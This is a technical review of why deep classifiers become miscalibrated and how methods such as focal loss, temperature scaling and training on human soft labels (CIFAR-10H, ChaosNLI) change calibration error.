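Overconfidence became a well-known problem through standard image benchmarks. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a 5-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet.

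### Test loss rises while test error falls

Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer ResNet through training on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250, the test error and test NLL immediately dropped. The test NLL then rose while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They attribute the rise to the network becoming more confident after fitting almost every training label. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

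ECE on the training images does not show this. *ESD* (Yoon, Tee et al., 2023) plots ECE during training with NLL, and it approaches zero on the training images while it climbs on the test images. Training accuracy is measured against the same labels that the network has fitted, so a network that has memorised the labels of the blurry cat-or-dog photographs looks almost perfectly calibrated on them, despite its 41-point gap on newly drawn labels.

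### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

To find out what had changed since LeNet, Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time on CIFAR-100.

Expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with depth in ResNets with 64 filters per layer, and with the number of filters per layer in 14-layer ResNets. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Adding batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a stable scale, made a 6-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whatever the learning rate.

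The last sweep varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, much like an L2 penalty. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay lowered ECE, even well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. By 2017 developers had largely moved to using less weight decay. The best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth as much as earlier ones.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality", which is reasonable because the sweeps show that these choices changed the networks' ECE, but not how. A deeper network can fit individual labels more easily, which is the memorisation account, but it may also fit the training set sooner and so spend more epochs raising its confidence on images that were never ambiguous.

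### The rise comes from the wrong answers

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 150 and 250, and tracked the correctly and incorrectly classified test images separately. From epoch 150, the average test NLL and the ECE both rose. The NLL of the correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole rise in NLL came from the misclassified ones. The entropy of the predictions fell in both groups, meaning the network also became more confident on the images it misclassified, which raised their loss.

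They attribute the growing certainty to growing weights, as in logistic regression on separable data.

If a network's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. At the end of training, the ResNet-50 had an error rate of 4.95% and an ECE of 4.35 points, 88% of the maximum, which implies an average confidence of about 99.4%. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture reached 75% of the maximum.

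### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed replacing NLL with focal loss, which other researchers had designed for detecting objects in images. With $\hat p$ for the predicted probability of the observed label, it is

$$-(1-\hat p)^\gamma\log\hat p$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The factor in front shrinks the loss on examples that the network already fits well. The gradient in the last layer equals the NLL gradient multiplied by

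$$g(\hat p,\gamma)=(1-\hat p)^\gamma-\gamma\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)^{\gamma-1}\log\hat p$$

For $\gamma=3$, this multiplier is about 1.3 when the observed label has a probability of 10%, 1 at 25%, 0.09 at 70%, 0.004 at 90% and 0.000004 at 99%. So the network learns slightly faster from badly fitted examples than it would with NLL, and almost stops learning from well-fitted ones.

The incentive to become certain doesn't disappear, since the loss on a single label is still lowest at 100%. But the push becomes very weak. For an example with a large margin $m$, NLL is about $e^{-m}$ and focal loss is about $e^{-(\gamma+1)m}$. The calculation that gave $m\approx\log t$ for NLL then gives

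$$m\approx\frac{\log t}{\gamma+1}$$

With focal loss and $\gamma=3$, raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes about ten thousand times as long as reaching 99%, compared with ten times as long with NLL. Consistent with this, the norm of the last layer's weights, which was at first higher with focal loss than with NLL, became lower between epochs 150 and 250, when the NLL network became miscalibrated.

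The table shows ResNet-50 results for the version that Mukhoti and colleagues recommend, which uses $\gamma=5$ when the observed label has a probability below 20% and $\gamma=3$ otherwise. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Loss | Test error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 4.95 | 4.35 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal | 4.98 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
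| CIFAR-100 | NLL | 23.3 | 17.5 | 3.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal | 23.2 | 4.50 | 2.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | NLL | 49.8 | 15.3 | 5.48 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Focal | 49.1 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

Focal loss had the lower ECE before temperature scaling in ten of their eleven combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a small language network that classified film reviews. Stopping the NLL network at the epoch with the lowest validation ECE improved its test ECE but gave it a much higher test error.

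Focal loss can make predictions underconfident on ambiguous inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues note that it isn't a proper loss in general, meaning that predicting the true label distribution doesn't always minimise the expected loss. If the blurry photograph had unlimited labels that split 70/30 in favour of cat, the prediction with the lowest expected focal loss for $\gamma=3$ would be about 56% cat. Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from two errors that partly cancel, because single labels push the prediction towards certainty while focal loss pushes it towards an even split.

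Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that focal loss discards useful information. They trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-100 and found an ECE of 19.5 points with NLL and 2.3 with focal loss. After temperature scaling, NLL had the lower ECE, at 1.35 compared with 2.14 for focal loss. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Their interpretation is that penalising confidence removes information about which images are hard, and no single temperature can restore it. A network trained with NLL is too confident everywhere but preserves more of the ordering of images by difficulty.

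This contradicts the last column of the table. The two groups used different networks and chose $\gamma$ differently, and focal loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about four points in Wang and colleagues' experiments but not in Mukhoti and colleagues'. The disputed differences after scaling are also mostly around a point or less. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that common calibration errors are sensitive to the choice of bins, which matters most for such small gaps. The choice of bins doesn't affect ECE when a network is overconfident in every bin. So the evidence that NLL produces large overconfidence is solid, but which loss is better after temperature scaling remains unsettled.

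### Calibration error and ranking during training

Splitting test NLL into calibration error and refinement error makes it easier to understand how NLL can rise while test error falls. Refinement error is low when the model's outputs distinguish the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Rethinking Early Stopping* estimates both errors by fitting a temperature on the validation images after every epoch. The loss after scaling estimates the refinement error, and the amount by which scaling reduces the loss estimates the calibration error.

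With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the refinement error reached its minimum at a later epoch than the total loss. So for some time after the validation loss started to rise, the network was still getting better at telling the classes apart, and only the scale of its confidence was getting worse. The paper repeated the comparison with two architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, training each model ten times per dataset. Choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling gave a lower final test loss than choosing the epoch with the lowest raw loss and then scaling. The learning rate schedule and the amount of regularisation affected how the calibration error changed during training.

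In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its validation ECE was lowest around epoch 60. Further training improved accuracy slightly but made the network much more overconfident. They split the images into those the network was certain about at epoch 60 and those it was uncertain about. With ordinary NLL training, confidence on the uncertain group then rose until it was close to confidence on the certain group. The network could have been memorising the labels of ambiguous images, but it could also have been learning difficult, unambiguous ones.

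The refinement error can continue to improve while the two groups merge in this way, because the network can retain the ranking of its images even when their confidences are all close to 100%. Two such confidences can come from logits that are far apart. With two classes, logit differences of 4.6 and 9.2 give confidences of 99% and 99.99%. Dividing both differences by 2.5, the temperature that Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 needed on CIFAR-10, changes the confidences to 86% and 98%.

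### Newer networks

Networks that start from random weights and train for many epochs with NLL are still overconfident. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way and measured ECEs of 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, 9.2 on CIFAR-100 and 5.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. Focal loss reduced all three to below 2 but lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points. Their NLL-trained CIFAR-100 network has the same error rate as Mukhoti and colleagues' network, about 23%, but roughly half the ECE, so differences in training can change ECE substantially even when the architecture and accuracy are the same.

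Large pretrained networks can instead be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six published image classifiers on ImageNet. The older ones tended to be overconfident. Three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and all three were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images, with an ECE of 9.4 points. An older Vision Transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) was right on 81.8%, with an ECE of 3.8. The newer networks were worse calibrated at first but easier to correct, as temperature scaling reduced ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 for the Vision Transformer.

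Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but they list architecture, the scale and diversity of the pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as candidates. One result counts against architecture as the main cause. When they fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on four sets of medical images, the less accurate networks were also worse calibrated, as in the older literature.

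*Rethinking Early Stopping* makes a similar distinction in the literature. Models that pass once over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, while those trained or fine-tuned for many epochs often aren't. The memorisation account predicts this difference. In a single pass, the network is scored on each label before training on it, so it can get a low loss only by predicting well. But this can't be the whole explanation for the underconfident networks, because they were also fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet labels.

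### How many benchmark images are ambiguous

All of these measurements fit the explanation that networks memorise single labels, but they provide little evidence about ambiguous inputs. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as well known that datasets like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain almost no aleatoric uncertainty. If so, most of the overconfidence on them comes from wrong answers about clear images. A network that is 99% certain that an obvious cat is a dog has a per-input error of 99 points, but the error is epistemic, and a better network would not make it.

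Accuracy and ECE alone can't show whether a network's overconfidence comes from ambiguous images. Suppose that 11% of the CIFAR-10 test images had 70/30 label distributions, and that a network was perfect on the rest but gave each ambiguous image a label drawn at random from its distribution, with 99% confidence. Its error rate would be 4.6% and its ECE about 4.5 points, close to the 4.95% and 4.35 of Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50. A network that misclassified 5% of clear images with 99% confidence would have nearly the same error rate and ECE. Telling the two apart requires several human labels per image, which researchers have since collected for CIFAR-10.

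Standard methods for calibrating confidence don't help either. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that they all assume one label per image and count an answer as correct only if it matches that label.

ImageNet's labels are much less clear-cut than CIFAR's. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated its validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that a third of them have more than one valid label, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the images show no ImageNet class at all. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a mobile phone and a desk. Every object in it is easy to recognise, but it is unclear which one the label names. In ImageNet, the choice of object usually depended on the search query that had retrieved the image.

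These flaws also affect the ECE figures. Supervised networks are up to 1.2 points more accurate under the new annotations, which accept any valid label. Their confidence stays the same, so the ECE of an overconfident network would fall by up to about a point, while that of an underconfident one such as ConvNeXt would rise slightly.

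## Items labelled by many people

Two groups of researchers have asked 50 to 100 people to label each item in standard test sets. Their answers give a direct estimate of each item's label distribution, which a single label can't provide.

### Fifty people per photograph

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, recruited 2,571 people online to sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs into the ten classes. Each person classified 200 photographs, and each photograph received about 51 answers. An obvious photograph appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the group excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. The remaining 511,400 answers form the dataset CIFAR-10H. The photographs are only 32 pixels across, which is why people disagree about some of them.

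Most of the photographs are clear. Peterson and colleagues found that the bulk of the disagreement was in about 30% of them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, scored each photograph. The score is one minus the share of people who chose the original CIFAR-10 label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. If everyone chose the original label, the score is 0. If 70% chose it and 30% chose one other label, the score is 0.6, and an even split between the two scores 1. More than 80% of the photographs score below 0.1. About 2% score above 0.7, which with two labels means that fewer than 65% of people chose the original one.

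Zhang and Evans also found that the photographs misclassified by published networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Errors are therefore more common on ambiguous photographs, but with those averages, no more than about four in ten errors can be on photographs as ambiguous as 70/30. The share may be higher for the best ordinary networks, because the average score of misclassified photographs rose as networks became more accurate.

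Scoring a network against individual people's answers also changes how overconfident it looks. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues drew one human answer at random for each test photograph, computed the ECE against those answers, and averaged over 100 repeats. They call this the true-label ECE, though each "true label" is one person's answer. For a ResNet-50 that was right on 97.3% of photographs by the original labels, it was 4.97 points. If the network is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE against the original labels can't exceed its error rate of 2.7 points. In that case, at least 2.3 of the 4.97 points come from photographs where the network agrees with the original label and some people don't. For a Vision Transformer with 98.1% accuracy, the same calculation gives at least 3.1 of 4.99 points. Some people disagreed because the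 photograph was blurry or they clicked the wrong button, so not all of this is ambiguity.

### A hundred people per pair of sentences

In natural language inference, a reader decides whether a short context makes a statement definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from existing test sets.

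The items come from three datasets. SNLI and MNLI, two standard inference datasets, contributed 3,113 items, chosen because only three of the five original labellers had agreed. The other 1,532 are the whole development set of αNLI, in which readers choose which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. Only the αNLI items show how common ambiguity is in an unselected dataset. Most of them had either strong agreement or strong disagreement. Nie and colleagues also collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original labellers had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, lower than the 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI but still above zero, so people can disagree about an item even when its five original labellers agreed.

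Some of the disagreement comes from how the items were made. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on aligning language models with ambiguous labels, describes how SNLI's writers saw the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each item therefore started with one intended answer, even if later readers disagreed. In one item, the caption describes an elderly woman making a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. Of a hundred readers, 35 chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction.

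When more people voted, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For example, three of the five original labellers thought that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Both rates overstate how unreliable a five-person vote usually is, because choosing items with a 3–2 split brings in some clear items on which the first five labellers happened to be unusual. A hundred people tend to agree more on those items. The αNLI items avoid this problem because nobody selected them for disagreement. Their single original annotation differed from the new majority on 11% of items.

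Nie and colleagues then trained language models in the usual way, on more than 900,000 pairs from SNLI and MNLI or about 170,000 αNLI items, and compared their predicted probabilities with the human distributions. The table shows the average KL divergence for two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text. The last row compares the human distribution with the answers of another 100 people on 200 items from each set.

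| Prediction | SNLI items | MNLI items | αNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| Another 100 people | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On two of the three sets, both models were further from the human distribution than a uniform distribution over the labels. On those two sets the larger model was further from it than the smaller one, although it matched the majority label more often on all three. We would expect this from a network that ranks the answers better but is too confident in its top choice, since KL divergence heavily penalises near-zero probabilities for answers that people do give.

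Baan and colleagues checked the direction of the error more directly by fine-tuning RoBERTa on SNLI and comparing its predictions with the human answers to the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. The average per-input error was 26 points, and the entropy of the predictions was on average 0.26 below that of the human answers, so the model was more certain than people were. For scale, they also built predictors from random samples of 20 of each item's 100 votes. On a two-way 70/30 item, such a predictor would be off by about 8 points on average.

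### Drawn labels and voted labels

In the benchmarks used to train these networks, some labels are one person's answer, which is a draw from the label distribution. Others were decided by a vote or by the dataset's creators. Both kinds can make a network overconfident, but for different reasons.

Suppose a training set contains a thousand blurry photographs, each of which 70% of people would label "cat". If one person labels each photograph, about 700 of the labels will be "cat", so a network that can't memorise individual photographs learns to predict "cat" with 70% probability. If each label is instead the majority vote of a large panel, all thousand labels are "cat". The expected NLL is then lowest when the network predicts "cat" with 100% probability, and adding a million more photographs labelled by majority vote wouldn't change that.

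The table compares the results when a new person labels the same photographs, assuming that training ends at 99% confidence wherever the loss is lowest at full confidence.

| Training labels | Network that pools similar photographs | Network that memorises each label |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 70% cat, right 70% of the time, NLL 0.61 | 99% on the stored answer, right 58% of the time, NLL 1.94 |
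| Vote of a large panel | 99% cat, right 70% of the time, NLL 1.39 | 99% cat, right 70% of the time, NLL 1.39 |

Memorising drawn labels does more damage than learning voted labels, because the network also learns the wrong top class for 30% of the photographs. Developers can prevent this memorisation with more data, a smaller network or a shorter training run, which all make the network pool labels across similar photographs. None of these can recover the 70/30 split from voted labels, because voted labels don't contain it.

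If 70% of people would label an image "cat", a network trained on the majority vote of three people learns to predict 78% cat, and one trained on the majority vote of five learns to predict 84%. A larger panel therefore identifies the most likely class more reliably but makes the predicted probability less accurate, unless the dataset keeps the individual votes.

Majority-vote labels in the test set also hide the overconfidence, because a network that assigns 99% probability to "cat" for each of these photographs looks almost perfectly calibrated against those labels.

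### Training on the human distributions

If networks become overconfident because the labels leave out disagreement, restoring it should make them less so. Peterson and colleagues tested this by training eight convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10H, once with the original labels and once with the human label distributions as soft labels. They trained on 9,000 photographs at a time and tested on the 50,000 that normally form the CIFAR-10 training set.

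With soft labels, the average test NLL fell from 0.7 to 0.5 and accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On less similar photographs from ImageNet, such as zebras that count as horses, NLL fell from 2.9 to 1.8 and accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

A further experiment compared several kinds of training target. The researchers first trained each network on the 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, then continued training on 9,000 CIFAR-10H photographs. They measured the cross-entropy against the human answers for the remaining 1,000, rotating through all ten such splits. A lower cross-entropy is better, but it cannot reach zero because people's answers vary.

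| Training target in the second stage | Pre-activation ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Original labels | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Average human distribution for the class | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Human distribution for the photograph | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| New label drawn from that distribution every epoch | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

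Mixup blends pairs of photographs and their labels, and uses no human answers beyond the original labels. For two of the three networks, it achieved more than half of the improvement gained by replacing the original labels with individual soft labels. The class averages did so for all three. Any target that stops the network becoming certain therefore provides much of the benefit. Labels that show which photographs people disagree about add a smaller but consistent gain.

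Drawing a new label every epoch worked as well as training on the full distribution. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues trained on faces with invented disease risks, new labels every epoch prevented the predicted probabilities from collapsing. This result doesn't show that one stored answer per photograph would be enough, because the network trained on many draws for each photograph over 150 epochs. Peterson and colleagues didn't train with a single fixed draw per photograph. Doing so would have helped to separate the harm of memorising one person's answer from the harm of labels that contain no disagreement.

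On the held-out CIFAR-10H photographs, scored against the original labels instead of the human answers, the networks trained on individual soft labels had a slightly higher cross-entropy than those trained on the original labels (0.21 against 0.19, 0.21 against 0.20, and 0.17 against 0.14). But on newly collected photographs that resemble CIFAR-10, their cross-entropy was clearly lower (0.49 against 0.61, 0.49 against 0.62, and 0.40 against 0.51).

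Nie and colleagues didn't train on the ChaosNLI distributions, but Baan and colleagues cite later studies that did, to bring models closer to the human answers. For images, Tao and colleagues cite CIFAR-10S, a companion dataset in which every labeller gave probabilities instead of a single answer. Training on these probabilities also improved calibration compared with training on combined hard labels.

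### Temperature scaling with the wrong target

Temperature scaling can make overconfidence worse if the held-out labels are chosen by majority vote. Tao and colleagues show this with points in the plane that form three clusters. Everyone agrees on the labels of the left and right clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of people choose class 1 and 30% choose class 2, so the voted label is always class 1. The researchers trained a small network on voted labels and fitted the temperature on more voted labels.

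| | ECE against voted labels | True-label ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 3.25 | 6.26 |
| After temperature scaling | 1.11 | 9.64 |

The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raises confidence. Measured against the voted labels, the network had been underconfident on the middle cluster, and temperature scaling corrected this by moving its predictions further from 70/30. Platt scaling and histogram binning (which replaces each confidence by the accuracy of similar predictions) gave almost the same result, with true-label ECEs of 9.70 and 9.65. A developer with only voted labels would have seen an improvement from all three methods.

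Tao and colleagues also prove that the temperature fitted to voted labels is too low when the network is more confident than people are. With two classes, the reason takes one line of algebra. Let $z$ be the logit difference in favour of the voted class, $\hat p_T=\sigma(z/T)$ the probability of that class after scaling, and $q$ the share of people who chose it. The loss against the human distribution is

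$$-q\log\hat p_T-(1-q)\log(1-\hat p_T)=-\log\hat p_T+(1-q)\frac{z}{T}$$

The first term on the right is the loss against the voted label. The second is zero if everyone agrees, and otherwise falls as $T$ rises, provided the network favours the voted class. Fitting $T$ to the human distribution therefore gives a higher temperature than fitting it to the voted label.

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the temperature was 2.03 with voted labels and 3.18 with human distributions. For a photograph with a logit difference of 9.2, these temperatures lower the confidence from 99.99% to 98.9% and 94.7%, respectively.

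The next table gives true-label ECE in points for the two datasets with real human answers. The matrix method replaces the single temperature with a full linear map of the logits, which has 110 parameters for ten classes. In each case, the correction was fitted on half of the items and tested on the other half.

| Correction | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, Vision Transformer | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-large | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa |
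|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, voted labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Matrix, voted labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, human distributions | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature, one drawn answer per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Matrix, human distributions | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |

With voted labels, the more flexible method did slightly worse than a single temperature in every column, so the labels were the limiting factor. With human distributions, the matrix method reduced true-label ECE by 71% to 84% relative to ordinary temperature scaling. Tao and colleagues report a wider range, 55% to 87%, but both extremes come from skin-image datasets with simulated labellers.

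Fitting the temperature to one drawn answer per item worked about as well as fitting it to the full distribution, within 0.6 points in all eight combinations of dataset and network. Single labels do more harm during training because a network with millions of parameters can fit each answer separately, whereas a temperature is one number fitted to thousands of answers together, so it reflects the disagreement among them. On CIFAR-10H, a temperature fitted on about 250 photographs already brought the true-label ECE below 2 points. The answers do have to come from randomly chosen people, since one voted label per item has the bias described above.

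When only voted labels exist, Tao and colleagues suggest softening them. They measure the average probability the network gives to classes other than the voted one, spread that amount evenly over all the classes, and fit the temperature to the resulting labels. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, this gave a true-label ECE of 1.57, close to the result with real human distributions. The method works only if that average probability is close to the average share of people who choose a class other than the voted one. For one network on skin images, it gave a temperature of 3.98, while fitting to simulated human distributions gave 2.68, and ECE fell only from 17.0 to 15.5.

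Even with a better target, temperature scaling uses one temperature for all items. After ordinary temperature scaling, the average gap between the network's confidence and the share of people who chose its answer grew steadily with the entropy of the human answers. On ChaosNLI, the average gap was between 19 and 25 percentage points.

### Does ECE make sense when people disagree?

Baan and colleagues require a calibration measure to give a perfect score to a classifier that outputs the human label distribution for every item. ECE computed against majority votes does not meet this requirement. On the SNLI items in ChaosNLI, such a classifier has an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa has a lower ECE of 0.14 even though its predictions are 26 points away from the human distribution on average.

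Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but reduced its average per-input error only from 26 to 22 points. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items themselves, which favoured scaling. Scaling removed some of the worst errors but worsened some predictions that had been almost exactly right. The average entropy of the predictions went from 0.26 below the human value to 0.12 above it, so the model became too uncertain on average.

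They propose comparing the model with people item by item instead. Besides total variation distance, they measure the difference in entropy and whether the model ranks all the labels in the same order as people do. The tutorial *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains that these last two measures are weaker. If the only labels are cat and dog, predictions of 70% cat and 70% dog have the same entropy, and predictions of 51/49 and 99/1 rank the labels in the same order.

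According to Tao and colleagues, Baan and colleagues showed that ECE is ill-defined when no single label is correct. Tao and colleagues keep ECE but change what counts as correct. True-label ECE estimates how overconfident the network will seem to a user who compares its answers with those of one randomly chosen person. A classifier that outputs the distribution of human labels has a true-label ECE of zero, up to sampling error, which meets Baan and colleagues' requirement. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) is another attempt to adapt calibration error to probabilistic labels.

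True-label ECE avoids the problem with voted labels but still averages over examples, so the network that always predicts 85% cat on the half-clear, half-ambiguous test set gets a score of zero. Tao and colleagues partly address this by also reporting the NLL against the human distributions, which penalises such a network.

### How far to trust the annotators

All of these comparisons treat the share of people who chose each label as the correct probability. For a 70/30 item, that share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 people, 6 with 51 and 26 with three. This noise matters little when a developer fits one temperature to thousands of items, because it averages out. Tao and colleagues found that using all 51 answers per photograph instead of two lowered the true-label ECE by less than 0.3 points. The noise matters much more for per-input error, because a perfect predictor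 judged against three people's answers would look badly wrong on many ambiguous items. Baan and colleagues add that datasets with few labels per item are likely to understate disagreement.

Careless answers have the opposite effect, and majority voting would remove the real disagreement along with them. Nie and colleagues therefore screened people on items where more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. About 40% failed the opening test, and another 14% were blocked later. Those who stayed still matched the agreed answer only about 92% of the time. If people slip about as often on other clear items, a clear item looks like a 92/8 item, and a network that is rightly 99% confident in it looks 7 points overconfident. The screening may also have hidden some real disagreement, because people were shown the agreed answer whenever they gave a different one.

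People's answers may measure their own uncertainty, which a network need not share. The original CIFAR-10 label records what the photograph shows, and a network that has seen 50,000 similar photographs may recognise a blurry cat better than someone who looks at it for a few seconds. If so, the people's 70/30 split is partly epistemic, and a network that is 90% confident may be right to be. That would explain why soft labels raised the cross-entropy against the original labels on held-out photographs, although the differences are small. In language inference, by contrast, there is usually nothing for the network to know beyond what readers take the sentences to mean. Even there, Baan and colleagues warn that one distribution for all readers is a simplification. If two groups read a sentence differently, the average may describe neither of them.

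The same questions apply when deciding how much weight to give a panel of doctors, but the evidence in medicine is thinner. Tao and colleagues tested two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, where ordinary temperature scaling left true-label ECEs of 17 to 25 points. No public panel data exist for these images, so they simulated nine dermatologists per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST. For ISIC 2019, they used a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, which gives every melanoma the same 73% chance of being called a melanoma, whether it is obvious or borderline. The large errors therefore depend on an assumed amount of disagreement, and the simulation can't show whether networks are more overconfident on the lesions that doctors find difficult.

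They also cite a dermatology study by Stutz and colleagues that used conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of diagnoses meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. When the researchers calibrated the sets on labels chosen by vote, they fell short of that rate by up to 10 percentage points when judged against the experts' full range of answers.

Tao and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on chest X-rays, where one dataset has labels from three independent radiologists for each of 15,000 images and another has labels from five for its test set. Those would be enough labels to fit a temperature but not to judge individual predictions, because three radiologists will often agree on an image that would split a larger panel 70/30.

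## Methods that prevent or correct the overconfidence

If networks become overconfident because they memorise single labels, a remedy should work only to the extent that it addresses those labels. Early stopping, L2 penalties and focal loss all slow the growth in confidence, and human soft labels replace the single label with a distribution. Other methods adjust the network after training, blend the training examples, average several networks or collect a second label.

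### Why one temperature may not be enough

Temperature scaling can correct a network's average confidence, but the network still ranks the classes it memorised highest. With many classes, even the best temperature can leave a large error in the probabilities of the other classes.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove this with the example from their work on confident neighbourhoods. Each of the $k$ classes is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the intervals overlap in pairs, with each overlap having length $1-\alpha$. The training set has $N$ examples with one label each.

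The theorem assumes that, at every training example, the logit of the observed label exceeds all the others by more than $\log k$, and the other logits lie within a constant of one another. It also assumes that the network is regular, meaning that for a fixed share of the training examples in each overlap, the logit of the observed label barely changes within a distance of $k/(4N)$.

That distance comes from the density of the examples. Each class has about $N/k$ examples per unit of length, so a neighbourhood of this radius contains half an example of the other class on average. At least half of the examples therefore have no contradicting label nearby, and a network can be confident throughout their neighbourhoods. There are roughly $(1-\alpha)N/k$ of these neighbourhoods, each with a length proportional to $k/N$. Together they cover a fixed share of the overlap however large $N$ becomes,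 so more data doesn't help.

Chidambaram and Ge prove that the expected KL divergence from the label distribution is then at least

$$c\,(1-\alpha-1/k)\log k$$

for some constant $c$, even if someone who knows the true probabilities chooses the temperature. With many classes, that is no better than a uniform guess, up to a constant factor.

A simplified version shows where the $\log k$ comes from. Suppose the network gives its memorised label a probability $q$ and splits the rest evenly among the other $k-1$ classes. Changing the temperature changes only $q$. In the overlap the expected NLL is

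$$-\tfrac12\log q-\tfrac12\log\frac{1-q}{k-1}$$

which is lowest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\log 2+\tfrac12\log(k-1)$. That is 0.69 for two classes, 1.79 for ten and 2.99 for a hundred. The true distribution has an NLL of 0.69 in every case.

At $q=\tfrac12$ the network is 50% confident and right half the time, so its ECE is zero. The remaining error comes only from how it divides the other 50% among the other classes. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a temperature that gives the top class the right confidence in the overlap. With two classes, this calculation shows no loss.

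The result also depends heavily on the other logits being roughly equal. A network that has memorised "cat" for a blurry photograph might still give "dog" a much higher logit than "lorry", and a higher temperature would then give "dog" most of the probability taken from "cat". Chidambaram and Ge measured the gap between the top logit and the runner-up in trained networks (on CIFAR-10 the two averaged 14.6 and 0.4), but this gap doesn't measure the spread among the rest. Their evidence for regularity is that the gap barely changed at random points up to 10 units from each training image, which is about the shortest distance to an image with a different label. They call this an initial attempt at justification.

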